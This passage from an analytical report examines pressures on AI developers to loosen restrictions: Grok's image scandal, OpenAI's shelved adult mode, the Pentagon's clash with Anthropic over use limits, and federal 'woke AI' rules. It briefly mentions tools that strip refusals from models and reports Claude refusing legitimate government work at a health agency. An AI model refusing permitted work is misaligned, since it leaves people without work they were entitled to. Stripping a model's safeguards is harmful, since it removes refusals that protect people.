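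Legal costs may still grow for the company, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Virginia and Oregon sued it on November 23, 2026, and Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law, or $250 million for every 100,000 violations. Virginia has also asked the court to take away any profit from the violations, which would remove the gain from loosening restrictions. The company replied that such images have no place in Grok and that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

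The scandal over the images didn't visibly reduce xAI's funding. On January 6, when they were already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Its investors had probably committed before the scandal, so the announcement is weak evidence that they didn't care about it. SpaceX's purchase of xAI is also weak evidence, because Musk ran both companies.

### OpenAI's plan for adult content

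OpenAI considered a much smaller loosening over the same months. According to Parameter, its "adult mode" would have let adults who passed an age check have sexual text conversations, but not get explicit images, audio or video. Unlike xAI, OpenAI wanted to loosen a content rule while keeping its misuse safeguards unchanged.

| Date | What happened | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman announced erotica for verified adults, due in December | Adults should be free to choose |
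| December 2025 | The launch slipped to the first quarter of 2026 | Altman had told staff to concentrate on core products |
| January 2026 | OpenAI's advisers clashed with its executives | One feared it might build a "sexy suicide coach" |
| March 2026 | OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely | Other products came first, and it wanted more research |
| September 2026 | OpenAI was still considering the idea, with no date | It had yet to overcome the difficulties behind the earlier delays |

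Altman first defended the plan on principle, answering objections by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). In January, the advisers objected over harm to users. Slashdot's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Erotic Mode* (2026) quotes their warning, which first appeared in the Wall Street Journal.

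OpenAI told reporters that it dropped its plan for a ChatGPT adult mode because it was refocusing on other products, according to TechSpot. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reported that the company also wanted long-term research into how intimate conversations with AI affect people. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reported that the Financial Times' anonymous sources put more weight on criticism from investors and resistance inside the company.

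OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The Next Web noted that the company closed its video app, Sora, in the same week and gave the same reason. A company cutting projects will start with those that bring in little and annoy many people, and investors had already complained that adult mode offered too small a return for the risk. The Grok scandal, which broke between the announcement and the cancellation, probably made the risk look greater.

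Size may explain much of the difference between the two companies. In January 2025 Grok had 1.6% of the app market and ChatGPT had 69.1%. A newcomer has few cautious customers to lose and needs to give people a reason to try it. The market leader already serves schools, parents and offices, so loosening restrictions puts far more of its income at risk. This suggests that inversion is more likely among challengers, and that a challenger's incentive to stay loose should weaken as it grows.

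Meanwhile, OpenAI has been separating its users by age. In August 2026 it began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, a version that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). If OpenAI could sort users reliably, it could loosen the rule only for adults, but staff and investors who dislike the company's association with erotica would still object.

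### Investors who want fewer restrictions

Some investors favor looser AI on principle. In an October 2023 essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that slowing down AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. He listed "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the ideas he blamed for turning society against technology. In August 2023, his firm had announced grants to developers of open models, including Nous Research and the programmer who later made Venice's uncensored model. The grants were small by the standards of AI, but the firm took no shares in return, which makes them a particularly clear case of paying for looser AI.

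Another argument for loosening restrictions is that they concentrate power. The developer of a free tool for removing refusals told NPR that a handful of companies now decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. People who fund open models often make similar arguments. This argument is stronger against content rules than against misuse safeguards, because stopping people from building biological weapons doesn't obviously make them less free. It also doesn't require removing refusals, because an open-weight model with refusals still weakens the big companies' control.

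Most of the money that reaches AI developers with loose restrictions seems to come from investors who have other reasons for backing them. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in xAI, but also in OpenAI and in Safe Superintelligence, which advertises safety in its name. The cryptocurrency investor Paradigm led a $50 million investment in Nous in 2025, when Nous was promoting a way to train models on computers scattered around the world. An investor who wants loose restrictions would value a company less if it became stricter, while one who merely tolerates them would be just as happy with growth from another source and would want the company to become stricter once lawsuits cost more than the extra customers bring in.

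SpaceX's investors seem to tolerate its chatbot's loose restrictions rather than invest because of them. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its share sale, assumed a price of $135, which would value the company's existing shares at about $1.7 trillion. A chatbot with 1.9 million paying subscribers would hardly justify that valuation, and the AI division, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025. The prospectus presents rockets, satellites and AI data centres as reasons to buy, and lists spicy mode among the risks.

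Investors can do little about Grok except decline to buy SpaceX shares, because Musk will keep most of the votes. SpaceX's AI division also has a source of money that doesn't depend on Grok's appeal. Zeff and Dave report that Anthropic, whose safeguards Abliteration's customers are trying to escape, has agreed to pay $15 billion a year to use SpaceX's data centres. That is more than four times the AI division's 2025 revenue.

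## Defence buyers who want no vendor limits on use

The US Department of War has more leverage over AI developers than an individual user, who can do little more than switch to a looser chatbot. In early 2026, the department cancelled Anthropic's contracts, labelled the company a security risk and told its own suppliers to stop dealing with it, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

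### Four equal contracts and a new rule

In July 2025 the Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the paperwork, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools for purposes including logistics, intelligence and "warfighting".

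All four contracts had the same ceiling, although xAI advertised loose restrictions and Anthropic advertised safety. At that point the Department was not visibly paying more for looser restrictions, though the companies may have gone on to earn different amounts under those ceilings.

Anthropic's policy for the Department already had fewer restrictions than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The policy still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months, then gave it a Top Secret clearance with those two limits in place.

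On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which gave the department's purchasing officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. Hegseth also wanted models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning those from models that don't quite behave as intended.

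The memo also requires suppliers to be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the models must do well on new benchmarks of "objectivity", free of what Hegseth called ideological tuning. A developer could still delay a public release for safety testing, because the 30 days start at release, but it would have little time for separate checks on a military version.

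In the same month, during the scandal over Grok's sexualized images, the Department announced that it would adopt the chatbot. Grok's advertised lack of political caution suited the memo's demands. But xAI had held its contract since July, and stricter rivals had contracts just as large. The announcement is better evidence that the scandal didn't deter the Department than that loose restrictions won xAI the business.

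### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Department's three million staff access to AI models. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Amodei spent the next three months exchanging emails and draft contract terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended if the Department used it for surveillance. He offered to help the Department switch suppliers if it found the limits unacceptable.

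Matters worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. According to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic afterwards raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the use of its technology. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company did not object to how it had used Claude.

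| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" |
| February 26 | Amodei refuses in a public statement |
| February 27 | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces that Anthropic is a "supply chain risk" and bans military contractors from any commercial activity with it |
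| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal designation, under two different laws |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| March 26 | The California court suspends the measures before it |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declines to suspend the other designation |
| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Department, 2–1 |
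| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then threatened that the Department might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Although the threats imply conflicting views of Claude, as too dangerous to use and too important to lose, both make sense as ways of getting Anthropic to sign.

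The negotiations continued after the punishment. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two laws Hegseth used go to different courts. The older law, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, for instance to deny its use.

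In California, Judge Rita Lin threw out the designation under Section 3252, along with Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

Much of Lin's evidence was the government's own behaviour. The military had worked with Anthropic under the same limits for two years without calling them a security risk. Michael's friendly email of March 4 was hard to reconcile with a memo two days earlier in which he called the company hostile. By April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, then its newest model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

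The appeals court considered similar facts but reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

| Question | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require hostile intent? | Yes, because Section 3252 refers to an adversary | No, because the 2018 law refers to any person |
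| Can Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It can't reach or change a model once the military has it | It shapes each new version in training, and the military needs new versions |
| Has Claude refused government work? | Yes, at a health agency using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix this | Yes, on more than one occasion |
| Why did the Department act? | Anthropic had criticised it publicly | Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |

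The majority's strongest practical argument is about new versions. A model on a military network doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't switch it off. But Hegseth's January memo calls for the latest models within 30 days, so the Department depends on whatever the developer builds into the next version. The majority wrote that the Department can't use systems "trapped in amber".

The same argument applies to every developer, though. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. It said Anthropic was different because the Department no longer trusted it.

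Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and Henderson took this to mean that Congress was worried about deliberate, deceptive attacks. The majority gave the word a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to the trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Henderson objected that this meaning would make a supplier a security risk for openly enforcing a contract term the Department disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

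The 2018 designation therefore still excludes Claude from the Department's systems and from contractors' work on them, but the wider ban is gone. Even before Lin's final ruling, government lawyers had conceded that the Section 3252 designation didn't stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

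Anthropic has requested a rehearing, arguing that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

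The courts' disagreement about the Department's motive also matters for reputation. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the Department punished Anthropic for keeping a use limit, and would also have punished a company that kept the same limit quietly. If Lin is right, the Department punished Anthropic for defending the limit in public. A developer could then keep its limits and avoid punishment by staying silent, but it would get no credit from people who approve of the limits. The government told Lin that it would have acted the same way had Anthropic said nothing publicly. She didn't believe it, partly because nobody at the Department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

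### What OpenAI and other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. Anthropic had just been punished for keeping nearly the same two limits, so either the Department gave OpenAI something it had refused Anthropic or OpenAI's limits were weaker.

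Amodei took the second view. In a memo to his staff that leaked a few days later, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". His opinion needs some discounting, because OpenAI had just taken his customer. Such limits add something only if they forbid a use that the law allows, so a military customer gives up nothing by promising not to conduct illegal surveillance.

The public could not apply that test because it saw OpenAI's announcement but not the contract. This is a case of separate observation, in which each audience sees only the conduct directed at it. Part of the paperwork became public in September, when Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

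Both sides deny that they agreed to those words. A Chinese account of the story, 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026), sets out the evidence:

- The phrase appears in an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 contract. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government, shows OpenAI accepting the expanded version on February 6.
- OpenAI says the document with the phrase seems to be an early draft. It says that it rejected the wording, that the Department agreed to delete it, and that the signed agreement doesn't contain it.
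- The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.
- A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the Department's lawyers withdrew the confirmation and said they needed more time.
- A Department spokesman then said that the phrase appears in no current contract with OpenAI.

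The spokesman's statement would be true even if an earlier contract had contained the phrase, and the evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI ever signed such a contract. But OpenAI's own account confirms that the Department proposed the wording, which shows what this buyer wanted.

The request also went further than an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two use limits or even seeing what the military did with Claude. Refusals come from the model itself, so a low refusal rate requires the developer to train or configure the model differently. Some of those changes would be harmless. A public chatbot has reason to be wary of questions about explosives, but a soldier may need to ask them for work. The health agency whose requests Claude refused had a similar problem, and Anthropic helped to solve it without dropping either of its limits. But meeting a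 general demand for few refusals would remove both the unnecessary ones and any that might stop an unlawful order.

In May 2026 the Department reached agreements with eight companies. With so many suppliers, it has less to lose by excluding any one of them, and each has less power to insist on its own limits.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic's 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $15 billion a year the company has agreed to pay for SpaceX's data centres. Anthropic could easily have absorbed the loss and kept to its principles if the Department had done nothing more than cancel the contract.

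The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. The company told the California court that the full set of measures, if they lasted, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50–100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

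Anthropic made these estimates for a lawsuit in which larger losses helped its case, though the government didn't dispute that customers were reconsidering. The California court's March 26 order also stopped most of the damage after four weeks. If the government had enforced the ban as Hegseth first announced it, companies such as SpaceX, a military supplier, would have had to choose between the Department and Anthropic.

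The refusal may have offset some of these losses by winning Anthropic customers. Claude's app gained 7 million daily users between March and April. The dispute was in the news, but Claude was also improving and Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from people who admired the refusal. A rough calculation indicates how many of them would have to subscribe to make up for the losses, assuming each pays $20 a month and ignoring the cost of serving them.

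| Loss to replace | Size per year | New subscribers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The contract, at its ceiling | $100 million | About 417,000 |
| The least that "multiple billions" could mean | $2 billion | About 8.3 million |

To replace the revenue from the Department's contract, Anthropic would have needed about 6% of the app's 7 million additional daily users to be new subscribers who came because of the dispute, which is plausible. To replace the larger sum, the revenue from everyone who does business with the Department, it would have needed more new subscribers than the app's entire increase in daily users.

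OpenAI's gains and losses were smaller. It kept a contract with the same $200 million ceiling and gained a place on classified networks just as a rival was losing one. But it faced protests in March over the contract, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. A company's staff rarely side with a competitor in court, and a developer that depends on scarce researchers has to take it seriously when they do. But signing a brief is a much smaller sacrifice for an employee than resigning, so it is a weak sign of what OpenAI might lose.

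L is a developer's loss from being seen to loosen restrictions. The Department alone made L negative for use limits in Anthropic's dealings with it, so Anthropic stood to gain there by loosening them. Whether L was negative for the company as a whole depended on the ban on commercial dealings. With the ban in force, Anthropic stood to lose billions by keeping two limits that protected people who weren't its customers. Without the ban, the potential loss was small enough that the approval of users and staff could outweigh it.

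### Whether the punishment changed anyone's policy

Anthropic gave up some restrictions during ordinary negotiations in 2025, before anyone had threatened it, but it kept its two limits. It therefore conceded more in the hope of a large deployment on GenAI.mil than under the threat of exclusion.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development in the same month as the ultimatum. The pledge was a safety commitment, and the Department's demands concerned use limits, so the timing alone is poor evidence that the ultimatum caused Anthropic to drop it.

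OpenAI's expanded contract dates from February 6, three weeks before the designation, so fear of a similar designation can't explain it. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If that is true, the Department mostly replaced a supplier that had limits with suppliers that already had fewer.

A deterrent effect would be hard to observe because a developer that decides not to ask for a limit leaves no record. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning. The associations had reason to exaggerate, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes the fear more reasonable than it was in March. The January memo probably has a stronger effect than the designation. It requires every new AI contract to contain the clause, so a developer with use limits can't sell to the Department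 unless somebody makes an exception.

### What NSPM-11 changed

On June 5, 2026, President Trump extended part of this policy from the Department of War to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the previous administration's memorandum on the subject and made four changes that matter to developers.

Agencies must use contract terms or "other means" to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system they rely on, or significantly change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, summarised by Fudan University, links this rule directly to the Anthropic dispute.

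Agencies must also end contracts with any company that has repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including contracts in which the company is only a subcontractor. They may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time, because an agency that depends on one developer's model can't always replace it quickly.

The memorandum orders agencies to buy from several developers and to bring in new models faster. This weakens the bargaining position of every developer, including those that accept all the government's terms.

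The Secretary of War had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, and must now review it every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

NSPM-11 does not mention "any lawful use" and does not expressly forbid use limits. A limit that exists only on paper, like Anthropic's, gives a developer no technical ability to block anything. But the D.C. Circuit later held that a developer can "deny" the use of its product just by declining to allow it. An agency that read the memorandum the same way could treat a use limit as a forbidden power to prevent use. Refusals that a developer trains into a model fit the memorandum's wording even more easily.

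The memorandum also places some restrictions on the government. Agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance, to censor free speech or to build in ideological bias, and commanders remain responsible for what their systems do. These rules cover part of what Anthropic wanted, but the government enforces them against itself. The ban on surveillance covers only what is unauthorised or already unlawful, while Amodei was concerned about surveillance that is still legal.

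### Who should set the limits

The case for the Department begins with democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress makes the laws that bind them, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If a company can forbid a lawful military use because it disagrees with that use, a private group has overruled the public on a question of war. The same argument applies under other administrations and to limits other than these two. A developer with different politics might forbid the use of its models to defend an ally, and people who supported Anthropic would then see the problem.

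Another argument against vendor limits concerns reliability. Phrases such as "mass surveillance" are vague, and someone has to interpret them, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the Department telephoned for permission. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could hardly rely on it when planning. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, makes this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). In his view, a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but it creates uncertainty if it supplies a vital system and keeps control over lawful uses of it.

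The first argument for Anthropic's position is that a developer knows more than its customers about how its models fail. Anthropic had concluded from its own tests that Claude could not safely select and attack targets without a human. Engineers in other industries tell customers what a product can't do, and a military buyer has as much reason to listen as anyone else. This argument supports only a temporary limit, because it no longer applies once the models become reliable enough.

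Anthropic's second argument is that a seller may decline to take part in something it believes is wrong if it says so openly and the buyer can go elsewhere. Hegseth himself said the buyer could, and Anthropic offered to help it switch. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance relies more on this argument than on the first, because better models would make such surveillance more effective and so, in Anthropic's view, more dangerous.

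The argument that an "any lawful use" clause sets adequate limits is weaker than it looks, because Congress has not written detailed rules for autonomous weapons. Much of what governs them is Directive 3000.09, which the Secretary can rewrite, so a developer that accepts the clause is relying on its customer to restrain itself. The opposing argument, that developers should be free to refuse a use, weakens as the number of capable developers falls. If the only three companies with good enough models all refused the same use, they would be setting military policy even if they didn't mean to.

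Much of each side's case is compatible with the other's. An elected government can insist on its terms, and a company can decline them and forgo the contract. Amodei offered to part on that basis, and Lin confirmed that the Department was free to choose another supplier. Neither democratic authority nor the need for reliable tools justifies making a company lose a bank's software business because it turned down a military contract. The Department's best reply is that its contractors use Claude too, so to stop relying on Claude it has to include their military work. If the law allows it, that justifies the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld, but not the ban on all commercial dealings that Hegseth announced in February.

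## The US federal government: from safety as censorship to safety as security

The Department of War objected to limits on how it could use AI. Other federal officials spent 2025 objecting to limits on what AI would say, which they often blamed on "safety". By the end of June 2026, the same administration had set up a process for vetting dangerous models and had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. The rules never went as far as the 2025 speeches, but a developer that relied on those speeches to predict what the government would reward could fairly feel misled.

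### Speeches, letters and a new name

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it he declared that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he defined neither. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The order required nothing of developers, but those that had worked with Biden's officials on safety now knew that the new administration might regard that work as an obstacle.

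On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). His four priorities included avoiding excessive regulation and removing ideological bias (Mintz, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, 2025). He also promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship" (Deseret News, 2025). Vance combined two complaints about safety rules, that they slow companies down and that they silence people. The two don't have to go together, since testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may delay the model's release while silencing almost nobody.

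A month later, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies asking for their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether officials had coerced or colluded with them to censor speech (MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025)). The 16 were exactly the companies that had signed Biden's voluntary safety commitments in 2023 and 2024. xAI, which hadn't signed them, didn't receive a letter.

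This is the clearest case from 2025 of safety work itself counting against a developer, but it probably did little harm. An index published by the House Judiciary Committee lists these letters separately from its subpoenas, so they were requests. Jordan's later inquiries focused less on what each company had promised. In November he subpoenaed OpenAI about its dealings with foreign governments over their rules on harmful content (Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025)). In March 2026 he pressed ten companies, this time including xAI but not Anthropic, for their correspondence with European regulators, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

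In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also gave the center the job of evaluating models for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI therefore kept the tests that matter most for misuse safeguards, and FedScoop judged that its main role was more or less the same as before.

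The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, along with three executive orders on politically neutral AI, data centers and exports (Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*). The plan had the same split. It recommended deleting references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the government's guide to managing AI risks, but it also recommended testing the most advanced models for national security risks.

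| Date in 2025 | Action | What officials attacked | What developers had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 23 | Executive Order 14179 | "Ideological bias" and Biden's policies | Nothing |
| February 11 | Vance's Paris speech | Caution, regulation and censorship | Nothing |
| March 13 | Jordan's letters | Talks with Biden's officials about content | Nothing by law, but Jordan requested documents |
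| June 3 | New name for the AI Safety Institute | Censorship in the name of security | Nothing, because testing stayed voluntary |
| July 23 | Order on "woke AI" | DEI | Meet two principles or lose federal contracts |

### What the "woke AI" order covers

Only the last of these threatened developers with a direct financial penalty. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models (the kind behind chatbots) that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't slant its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI".

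In the order, Trump gave three examples of what he wanted to stop. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third said that nobody should "misgender" another person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three are complaints about what a model will say or depict, and therefore about content rules or training with a similar effect. The order contains no complaint about a model that refused to help with a cyberattack or a weapon.

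The order is also limited to federal purchases, and Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate what AI models do in the private market. A developer may build in a political judgment as long as the user asks for it or can readily see it. A developer that breaks the terms gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If it doesn't, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model.

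In December, agencies received instructions for applying the executive order from Russell Vought, who runs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending. His memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the principle of neutrality but leaves out "such as DEI". It uses "woke" only when citing the order's title, and it reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*.

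Under the memo, agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

- an acceptable-use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks, protections and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report biased answers.

A developer that tests its models for danger and publishes the results already has most of this paperwork. One that does little testing would have to do more or submit a card with little in it. Despite its title, the "woke AI" order may therefore have a slightly positive effect on safety work.

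Vought's memo treated an acceptable-use policy as a routine document that every seller should have. Four weeks later, Hegseth demanded models free of usage policy constraints for the military. The two positions don't contradict each other, because Vought's requirements don't apply to national security systems. But if a developer had one policy for all its customers, one part of the government now wanted to see that policy while the military wanted it removed.

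The rules might reach misuse safeguards in one place. An agency that wants more detail may ask which types of output the developer restricts "via content moderation and safety filters", and the answer would include filters against nerve agents as well as filters against rude jokes. Vought wrote that such requests should focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles. It is hard to see how blocking a nerve agent recipe could be partisan, though a hostile official could still try to argue that it is. Agencies may also ask what a developer changed to comply with foreign regulations, which gives developers a reason not to apply a European content rule to everyone.

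Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

### What developers changed in 2025

Developers did change things while all this was happening, mostly in how their models handled politics and how their own documents described safety.

In February 2025, OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave, to promote "intellectual freedom" and discourage models from avoiding controversial subjects. Zeff (2025) reported in TechCrunch's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT* that the company denied doing this to please the new administration and said the change reflected its long-held belief in giving users control. The new guidelines still prohibited detailed instructions for building a bomb. In April, Meta announced that its Llama 4 models refused fewer than 2% of requests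 on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier version, and said that leading models had historically leaned left.

The evidence tying these changes to Washington is mostly timing. Both changes came months before the "woke AI" order, when the government had produced speeches and a review but no rule that developers could break. Both companies also had a commercial motive, since users dislike refusals. Washington may have influenced the timing and wording of the changes more than their substance.

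Deleted language is even weaker evidence. Wiggers (2025) reported in *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* that Anthropic had removed a page about Biden's voluntary commitments around the end of February. Anthropic said it remained committed to them and would make this clearer. In January, OpenAI had cut a policy paper's statement that models should aim to be politically unbiased by default. Trump would soon demand roughly that, so the cut makes little sense as an attempt to please him. OpenAI said it was streamlining the document.

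The link is stronger for tests of political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025, used about 500 questions and found the company's GPT-5 models 30% less biased than their predecessors. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November, compared answers to 1,350 pairs of requests written from opposing political sides. By then the order was in force and Vought's guidance was still pending, so a company that sold to agencies had an obvious reason to have results ready. The companies' tests may also have influenced the guidance. Vought's December memo gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as its example of a bias test, which is close to a description of the method Anthropic had published a month earlier.

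From March 2026, contracts explicitly require any developer that sells a language model to a civilian agency to supply the documents.

Safeguards against misuse, by contrast, became stricter. Anthropic introduced its strictest protections yet against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025, three months after Vance's speech, and OpenAI added similar ones for biology in July, the month of the "woke AI" order. The timing suggests that the two companies did not expect Washington to punish every kind of safety work.

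The money at stake was also tiny at first. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1. A developer that lost one of these deals would lose almost no revenue, though it might lose a chance at larger contracts later. Any influence the government had on developers in 2025 came more from what it might do next than from what it was paying.

### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

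In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to a small group of trusted partners. The Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that plans for a new directive on AI and cybersecurity followed.

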